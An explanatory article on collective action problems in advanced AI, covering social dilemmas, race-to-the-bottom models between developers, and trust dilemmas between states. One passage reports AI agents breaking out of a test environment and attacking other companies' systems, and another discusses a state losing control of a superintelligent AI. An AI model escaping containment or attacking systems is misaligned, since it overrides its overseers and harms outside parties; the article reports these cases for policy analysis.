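# Collective action problems in the deployment of advanced AI

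## Social dilemmas, public goods and coordination problems

A collective action problem arises when the members of a group would all gain if enough of them acted in a certain way, but each member has some reason not to. Social scientists have studied such problems for decades, in overgrazed pastures, polluted towns, trade unions and arms races. Advanced AI also raises them, because companies, governments and individuals decide separately whether to build it, how soon to release it and what to use it for, and some of the harm from each decision can fall on others.

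Scientific publishing is a current example. Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again by September 2026, when the server received 40,363 submissions, which produced almost 9,000 support tickets, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Boboris, writing for arXiv, names AI tools as one of the causes, since they make parts of research faster. On 1 October, arXiv capped every author at two new submissions a month as a stopgap. It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

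An author who finishes an extra paper with the help of AI gets nearly all the benefit, while everyone who uses the server shares the extra demand on moderators' time. Every other author is in the same position, so submissions pile up and all of them wait longer or get a more hurried check. The figures show that the load is growing much faster than it used to, but not that researchers are worse off on balance, since some of the extra papers are presumably good.

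The temptation to publish too much predates AI. In *Social Dilemmas*, a psychology review, Dawes (1980) remarked that untenured professors do best by publishing every article they can, however mediocre, and that nearly everyone then suffers from the flood of dubious information. Writing used to be slow enough to limit the volume. Dawes saw the same pattern in pollution and energy use, where modern technology had removed the old limits on what each person could consume.

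### The social dilemma

Dawes defined a social dilemma by two properties. Each person receives a higher payoff for defecting (the socially harmful choice) than for cooperating, whatever the others do. But everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

In symbols, take a group of *N* people. Let *D*(*m*) be what a defector gets when *m* people cooperate, and *C*(*m*) what a cooperator gets when *m* people cooperate, counting that cooperator. A social dilemma exists when

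- *D*(*m*) > *C*(*m* + 1) for every *m* from 0 to *N* − 1, and
- *D*(0) < *C*(*N*).

The first inequality compares the two choices open to one person while *m* others cooperate. Because it holds for every *m*, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the others do, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant choice. If everyone defects, the result is an equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain by changing their own choice alone. The second inequality means that everyone would have preferred a different outcome.

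The definition compares each person's payoffs only with that same person's other payoffs, so it avoids having to weigh a driver's comfort during a smog alert against the health of a cyclist's lungs. It also covers only external payoffs, such as money or security. People vote, give to charity and refrain from robbing banks even when these payoffs alone would favor doing otherwise. A situation can therefore meet the definition of a social dilemma without everyone defecting, and in experiments many people cooperate.

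### Public goods and commons

Most social dilemmas arise from an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who makes it. Exhaust fumes are a negative externality. Dawes uses Adam Smith's baker, who feeds the town by baking for profit, to show that self-interest does no damage where the externalities are positive. Whether the externalities of a given use of AI are negative or positive is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between uses.

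A public good, such as clean air, is non-excludable, meaning that people can use it whether or not they paid for it, and non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for others. Somebody still has to provide it, and this invites free riding, which is benefiting from others' contributions without contributing.

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) centres on free riding. A member of a large group bears the whole burden of contributing but receives only a small share of the resulting benefit. The annotated reading list *Collective Action* paraphrases the member's reasoning as the thought that somebody else will surely do it. Everyone can reason this way, so large groups tend to provide too little of what they all want. Olson's theory also explains why trade unionists stay away from meetings but vote overwhelmingly to make membership compulsory.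 The vote makes sense if each of them is willing to pay as long as the others must pay too.

Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" deals with a resource that people can use up. Herdsmen share a pasture, and each keeps all the profit from adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing. Dawes gave a numerical example. Ten herdsmen each keep one bull, and each bull grows to 1,000 pounds. If one herdsman adds a second bull, all eleven reach only 900 pounds. He now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the other nine herdsmen lose 900 pounds between them. The total weight of cattle falls by 100 pounds, yet every other herdsman has the same reason to add a bull.

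Hardin adds the problem of overuse to Olson's problem of undersupply, and the preprint server has some of both. The papers are a public good, since anyone can read them and no reader uses them up, while the moderators' hours are a commons that can be overused.

Neither argument shows that failure is inevitable. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that manage shared resources well. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) tries to diagnose coordination failures in labour markets and AI with one set of conditions, and lists the circumstances that helped the communities Ostrom studied: small groups, clear boundaries, the capacity to monitor, and sanctions that rise with the offence. Many commons lack these advantages.

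### A public-goods game with numbers

Experimenters reduce the problem to a game. Four players receive 10 tokens each. Each decides privately how many to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of how much each contributed.

Consider a single token. In a player's pocket it is worth 1. In the pot it becomes 1.6, and a quarter of that, 0.4, comes back to the giver. The other three players receive 0.4 each, or 1.2 together. Contributing the token therefore costs the giver 0.6 and makes the group 0.6 richer. A player who contributes *c* tokens when the whole group contributes *G* ends up with

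10 − *c* + 0.4*G*.

If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the outcomes are these:

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

Both of Dawes's conditions hold. A player who faces three contributors gets 22 by free riding and 16 by joining them, and the gap of 6 tokens is the same however many others contribute. Yet everyone gets 16 if all contribute and only 10 if nobody does. Three contributors earn 12 each, which is more than the 10 they would have if nobody contributed, even though the fourth player free rides. Two contributors earn only 8 each. A partial coalition can thus be worthwhile for its members if it is large enough, though each of them would still earn more by leaving it.

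The dilemma exists when the multiplier is greater than 1, so that the group gains, and smaller than the number of players, so that the giver loses. With four players and a multiplier of 5, each token would return 1.25 to its giver, and selfish players would contribute everything. With a multiplier of 1.6, increasing the group from four players to forty cuts the giver's return from 0.4 to 0.04, which illustrates Olson's point about group size. Dasdan states the matching condition for harm: if the private gain from defecting and the total damage are both fixed, each actor bears a smaller share of the damage as the group grows, and the incentive to defect gets stronger.

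A rule can also change the payoffs. Suppose the group charges each player 0.7 tokens for every token they keep. A kept token is then worth 0.3, while a contributed one still returns 0.4, so contributing becomes the selfish choice. But someone has to monitor the players and collect the charge, and in this game players decide in private.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

A social dilemma with two players is a prisoner's dilemma. The assurance game, or stag hunt, looks almost the same but calls for a different remedy. For example, two AI companies with new models might each choose between finishing their safety tests before release and releasing early. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

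| Own choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival waits | Prisoner's dilemma, rival releases early | Assurance game, rival waits | Assurance game, rival releases early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Release early | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two companies, a company whose rival waits gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If the rival releases early, it gets 1 by releasing early too and 0 by waiting. Each company therefore does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this argument from dominance in general form. Both companies release early and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had waited.

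The assurance game swaps the 3 and the 4. A company now prefers to wait if its rival waits, perhaps because it fears an accident with its own untested model more than it values a lead of a few months. There are two equilibria. If both wait, neither wants to change, and if both release early, neither wants to be the only one waiting. The bad outcome occurs when each company releases early because it fears the other will.

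Suppose each company learns for certain that its rival intends to wait. In the assurance game, both then wait. They needed only justified trust, and how confident they must be depends on the exact payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company is still tempted to release early, because doing so is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3. Only changing the payoffs will help there, for instance through a penalty, a reward or a liability rule. Dawes warns that these measures are expensive. A society that pays for policing ends up with less than if people had cooperated freely, and enforcement sometimes costs more than the cooperation is worth.

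An outsider can't tell just from seeing two companies rush whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since both games have an equilibrium in which everyone rushes. This uncertainty accounts for much of the disagreement about AI policy. It also arises in the study of war. As Dasdan recounts, the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which one state's armaments frighten another into arming, as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

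Chicken is a third possibility. It is the prisoner's dilemma with the 0 and the 1 swapped, so that both companies releasing early is worse for each than waiting while its rival releases. Each company then wants the other to give way and may try to force it to by publicly committing to an early release, but there is a danger that both will commit.

Repetition can also make a prisoner's dilemma easier to resolve. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new model, and each waits unless the other has released early, after which it always releases early too. With the payoffs above, a company that releases first gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Neither company then gains by releasing first as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. This works only if each company can see what the other did.

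Reciprocity also works best between two parties, which is why Dawes thought the repeated two-person game a poor model of most social dilemmas. With two players, the harm from defection falls on one identifiable opponent, who knows who caused it and can respond in kind. In a large group, the harm is spread thinly across many people, the defector may be anonymous, and nobody can punish one defector by defecting without hurting everyone else.

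### Developers, deployers and states

*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviews research on collective action problems in AI. Its main distinction is whether acting in the common interest also serves each party's own interest. Doing so may not serve a party's own interest in a race to build AI first, but it mostly does when parties are settling on a common technical platform, where they chiefly need to coordinate. In his summary of the paper, de Neufville (2021) adds that much depends on whether the goods are excludable or rivalrous, and on whether one actor's effort is enough or many must contribute.

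The most important developers are the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Their typical problem is a race in which being careful slows a company down, while part of the harm from carelessness would fall on others. They are few and interact repeatedly, so their situation is closer to the two-player case than that of most groups. But they can observe a rival's release much more easily than a shortcut in its testing.

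Deployers, those who put AI to use, number in the millions and include programmers and the authors who fill the preprint server. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when an AI agent assembles software from freely shared code. The programmer saves effort but no longer reads the documentation or reports bugs, and many of the volunteers and firms that maintain the code earn their return through that contact. If they have no other source of income, the model predicts less shared code, of lower quality, and a net loss of welfare despite higher productivity. The result is theoretical and depends on that condition about income, but it is close to a textbook case of Olson's problem, in which a public good has a great many users and no single user's restraint would make a difference.

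States compete for military and economic advantage. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, reports that opponents of an AI slowdown point to the contest between the United States and China, arguing that the winner might gain an advantage no rival could match. Dasdan illustrates this pressure with the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides rapidly expanded their production and use of drones while diplomats were discussing limits on new weapons. However, countries already at war are an extreme case, so their behavior is weak evidence of how rivals at peace would act.

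The groups also differ in who could change their payoffs. De Neufville names three kinds of solution (government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned) and expects no single one to cover every case. A government can regulate the developers and deployers in its own territory. But no government stands above states, so they must agree on any rules that bind them and enforce those rules among themselves.

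## The view that advanced AI requires binding cooperation

A company or state can break a promise to its rivals when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Some researchers conclude that advanced AI calls for binding cooperation, with limits that the parties set in advance, inspections that would reveal a breach, and penalties that outweigh the gains from a breach. In their view, even a developer that wants to be careful will cut corners if care means losing to a less careful rival.

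### What the argument assumes

The argument first assumes a large prize for leading in the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind", a passage quoted in the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The prize would do no harm if safe development were just as fast and easy as the alternative, but according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), developing AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier. If both assumptions hold, that can be enough to produce a race that the racers themselves would rather avoid.

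Harm to outsiders also suggests that an agreement among the developers alone would be too lax. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) describes two cases. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. The companies had no say over the models that attacked them. These cases don't establish what share of all harm from AI falls on outsiders, and a company can at least sue over a break-in. But if developers ignore such losses, they could agree on a pace that suits them but is too fast for everyone else. This risk is a reason to give governments a say in the limits.

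The reason for acting early is that some AI catastrophes could be irreversible. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophes from which humanity could recover from existential ones, from which it could not, and point out that nobody can learn from an existential mistake. Many safety rules came about after accidents. Liability law also works after the fact, and courts can't award damages if no one survives to pay or receive them. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that people still disagree about how much weight to give such unlikely disasters compared with the harms AI already causes.

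The case for binding cooperation rests on the speed of change. Repeated dealings keep rivals honest only while they can punish cheating later, and a permanent lead would make that impossible. Even without such a lead, reputation may work too slowly. Google's announcement, for example, came four months after the break-ins. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a scenario in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time. These timings are assumptions, and if progress is slower, the case for relying on reputation and ordinary law is stronger.

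The same assumptions also make an agreement harder to keep. In the passage that includes his remark about being left behind, Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful because a state could too easily break out of it and win. Inspectors must catch cheating more reliably when the prize is larger.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. It has four steps:

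1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

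Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If both teams maintain total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5.

However, each team can do better than that against a careful rival. If a team cuts its safety to about 0.82, its chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds, and its expected payoff rises to 0.54. The careful rival's payoff falls to 0.33, so the rival has a reason to cut its own safety.

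Suppose both teams have safety *s* and one of them lowers its own by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and winning is worth *s* more than losing, so the team gains about 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now 0.01 higher, so it also loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss as long as *s* is above 0.5, so the teams keep cutting safety until *s* reaches 0.5, where the two are equal and neither team wants to change its safety level. In general, the equilibrium is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or total safety (*s* = 1) if that exceeds 1.

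The race therefore ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what each would get if both kept to total safety. If they promised to do so, each would still be tempted to break the promise, even if it fully trusted the other to keep it. A team could gain at most about 0.044 by breaking it, so a guaranteed penalty worth 5% of the prize would deter it. If inspectors caught only one breach in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large.

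### More teams, more hostility, more information

The table gives the probability of disaster in four versions of the race, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
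| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams, each wins only one time in five, so a cut in safety is less likely to hurt the team that makes it but raises its chance of winning by the same amount. An exception occurs when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

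Less hostility always makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

"Racing to the Precipice", which models competition between AI teams, finds, surprisingly, that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough precautions to make overtaking it unattractive, and it needs few when the second team is close behind. An agreement on safety would need information about whether each team is taking its precautions, which inspectors could provide. The model's result concerns information about capability, so it does not count against inspections of this kind.

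*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a preregistered laboratory experiment in which participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants were playing a game rather than setting a company's budget, but the result supports the model's account of a laggard with little to lose.

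The model is greatly simplified. Its teams choose once and can't react to one another, only the winner's precautions matter, and it includes no one outside the teams. The teams race even though the winner would lose its whole prize in a disaster, so the race in this model doesn't depend on harm to outsiders.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the structure of the industry affects the race. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. According to a university summary, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model assumes that unsafe AGI might be catastrophic and that firms believe being first is enormously valuable.

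Their main result is that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could explain why some companies ask for rules that would also restrain them. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported such appeals from inside the industry.

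The policy findings are more mixed than the main result. Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI closer, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can also devote more to safety. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore make AGI less safe. Dziuda suggests combining measures that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A cautious, publicly funded AI project could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each of these policies improves welfare only in some circumstances.

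One finding suggests that cooperation could begin without a treaty, because if a single firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Gan is less optimistic. In his model, the rivals slow down only partly, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. A convincing commitment is also hard to make, because something has to stop the firm from changing its mind later.

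Whether more competitors mean more danger also depends on the model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied a contest in which the risk of catastrophe depends on the developer that imposes the fewest restrictions. A single developer is safer than competing ones, but two competitors can be the worst case, and adding more makes them less reckless. With many rivals, a small advantage is less likely to change who wins, so developers gain less from taking an extra risk. Merging five companies into two could therefore lower or raise the risk, while a limit that binds all of them doesn't require finding the right number of companies.

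### If safety also sells

The race models assume that careful companies fall behind, but customers may prefer a reliable product. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national AI strategy.

Suppose that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams recover half of the lead they lose by investing in safety. This has the same effect as doubling *µ*, so the last row of the table applies. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero if no team knows any team's capability, and from 67% to 33% or 42% otherwise. If teams recover the whole lead, they have no reason to cut safety and the race to the bottom disappears.

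The market is likely to reward some kinds of safety more than others. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its data. It has much less reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of a worldwide disaster, because it shares that benefit with everyone, including the customers of careless companies. Protection against such disasters is a public good, so the argument for binding rules still applies to it.

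More safety work does not necessarily slow the race. In Gan's scenario, labs initially use 5% of their computing power for safety. Requiring all of them to use 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because they respond by putting more into capability research.

### If the rivals share the prize

Sharing the prize weakens the argument for binding cooperation more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it amounts to lowering *e*. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, halving *e* is enough for two teams to choose total safety.

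Gan's calculations support the same conclusion. He models three labs competing for a commercial prize, all of which would lose everything in a catastrophe. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. He then removes these causes of racing separately and compares the results with those under a common rule that sets the pace for all three.

| Gan's scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
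|---|---|---|
| The labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that his racing labs would use half their computing power for research, so the model can't be used to test whether real labs race for the prize. It does indicate how much could change if there were no longer a prize for arriving first. The advantage of a common rule is then fairly small, 6% against 12%.

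AI may not offer such a prize. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) doubts that the winner of a race between states would gain a decisive advantage. Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*, reports that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas. If Dung and Furman are right, fewer situations call for binding rules.

In Polborn's model, players can be extremely reckless even when the prize is trivial compared with the damage from a catastrophe, as long as a small technical lead settles who gets it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads make victory much more likely. Sharing the prize reduces this danger because it makes a lead less decisive. No negotiation is needed if the market spreads the benefits by itself, but if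 rivals have to promise in advance to share their winnings, they need a way to enforce that promise.

### If the developer bears the harm

In the models above, the prospect of being destroyed in a disaster is often not enough to make a company careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner already loses everything in a disaster. In Gan's, the labs still face a 33% chance of catastrophe when each counts all the danger from its own research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason. If a catastrophe would hit every player whoever caused it, the loss appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out, so the fear of coming second decides what each player does.

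The cancellation depends on the danger being much the same whether or not one player holds back, so it fails if one player's restraint leads the other to hold back too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and can see what the other is doing. Safety measures improve at a steady rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of those measures, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

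If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from an equal start is not. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high risk, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing does not. Profit-seeking firms can then restrain themselves without any government. Root (2026) also suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

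Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a related model that is close to an assurance game. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The firms most need to see each other stop, and if they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes.

In both models, the firms care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. The models therefore treat a danger that is severe for the public but small for the firms as low risk, which gives the firms little reason to hold back. The case for binding rules is strongest for such dangers, because better information about a rival would not make either firm consider the harm to everyone else.

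## The view that the problem is mainly one of trust

Some researchers think that many AI races are assurance games, in which each party would hold back if it were confident that the others would too. Penalties would then matter less than good information about what the others intend and do.

### Why responsible development may go unrewarded

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies usually make their products safe because customers pay more for safe products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. They think such pressures explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, but expect them to be weaker for AI.

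Customers can't pay extra for safety they can't observe, and even the developer may not know how a neural network will fail. A company's reputation suffers only after an accident, which may be too late. Courts struggle with harms that many companies cause together, such as a loss of trust in online sources, and a company can't fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to a more lenient country. The paper predates the European Union's AI Act of 2024, so its remark that few rules deal specifically with AI is out of date.

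These weaknesses would affect even a company without rivals. With competition, every delay also puts a company at a disadvantage, provided that arriving first is valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

They also define a collective action problem more broadly than Dawes defined a social dilemma. Their definition requires only that each company be better off defecting, given what it expects the others to do, so it includes assurance games.

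### Five factors and a threshold

Suppose that two companies each choose between developing AI responsibly and cutting corners. The letters stand for one company's payoffs.

| Own choice | Rival develops responsibly | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Develop responsibly | *a* | *b* |
| Cut corners | *c* | *d* |

Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will develop responsibly. Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to one of these quantities:

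- High trust means a higher *p*.
- Shared upside means a higher *a*, the payoff when both are responsible.
- Low exposure means a higher *b*, so that a responsible company loses less if its rival cuts corners.
- Low advantage means a lower *c*, so that a company gains less by exploiting a responsible rival.
- Shared downside means a lower *d*, the payoff when both cut corners.

Responsible development has an expected payoff of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and cutting corners has one of *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. In an assurance game, *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*. Setting the two expected payoffs equal and solving for *p* gives the trust threshold. Responsible development is the better choice when

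*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

In the assurance game described earlier, waiting is worth 4 if the rival waits and 0 if it doesn't, while releasing early is worth 3 if the rival waits and 1 if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore better by 1 in the first case and worse by 1 in the second, so a company does better to wait if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to wait. At 60%, it expects 2.4 from waiting and 2.2 from releasing early, so it waits. At 40%, it expects 1.6 from waiting and 1.8 from releasing early, so it releases early.

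The next table changes one payoff at a time by half a point.

| Factor | Change | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| Shared upside | *a* rises from 4 to 4.5 | 40% |
| Low exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | *c* falls from 3 to 2.5 | 40% |
| Shared downside | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

Higher trust can raise the company's own estimate above the 50% threshold, but it doesn't change the threshold. If *c* rises to 4, the threshold reaches 100%. If *c* is above 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. A close contest pushes *c* higher.

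Most practical measures affect several payoffs at once. A fine for unsafe releases lowers *c* and *d*, and customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*. Trust can also grow or shrink by itself, since a company that sees its rival trusting it more has reason to trust that rival more in return.

The history of self-regulation suggests that trust works better when backed by enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions.

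### Why a race between states might be a trust dilemma

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work. It grants the racers two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. It argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state that is ahead.

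One danger is war, since a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. The leader would be safe from attack if the rival didn't understand the stakes, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader could try to work in secret, but a project of that size is hard to hide. The rival might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. The rival might also steal the technology, as the Soviet Union stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, and erase the lead.

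The leader could also lose control of its own AI. A system able to defeat every other military would threaten its owner too. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain such an advantage before other states caught up, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the US government and end the democracy that the United States was racing to protect.

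Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather have nobody build superintelligence than race for it. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a joint race 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.) The trust threshold, meaning how likely the rival must be to hold back before restraint is the better choice, is then one in nine, or 11%. Because this is so low, they think that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work. If joint restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50%.

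In another, less encouraging example of theirs, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous and cares only about survival, it will build. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure of China's restraint. So a low level of trust is enough only if racing is very dangerous, and not everyone agrees that racing would lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, though either might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly improving at an explosive rate.

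### How talk of a race can help to create one

In an assurance game, a false belief that a rival is racing can start a real race. If a state races whenever its confidence that its rival will hold back is below 50%, a fall in that confidence from 60% to 40% will make it start racing. The rival will notice and lose confidence too. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) therefore assesses the dangers of talking about AI as a race as well as those of an actual race. These dangers include pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict.

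More recently, Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. One of his co-authors gives evidence for this in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and focuses on getting industry to use AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI.

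Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government's plans. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The government's plans also can't show what China would do if it had more advanced chips or if the United States paused. They are decent evidence that the Chinese state isn't racing as fast as it can, but much weaker evidence that it would join a pause.

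Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the US government published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark about the effect of race talk, but it describes the process that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

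### A party that expects to win and survive

The main objection is that a state that expects to win, and to keep control of what it builds, will race even if it trusts its rival completely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version of this argument from the commentator Hunter Ash. He argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country under attack can strike back, but a country that had refrained from building AGI would have nothing to strike back with once its rival succeeded. Ash thinks racing therefore makes sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

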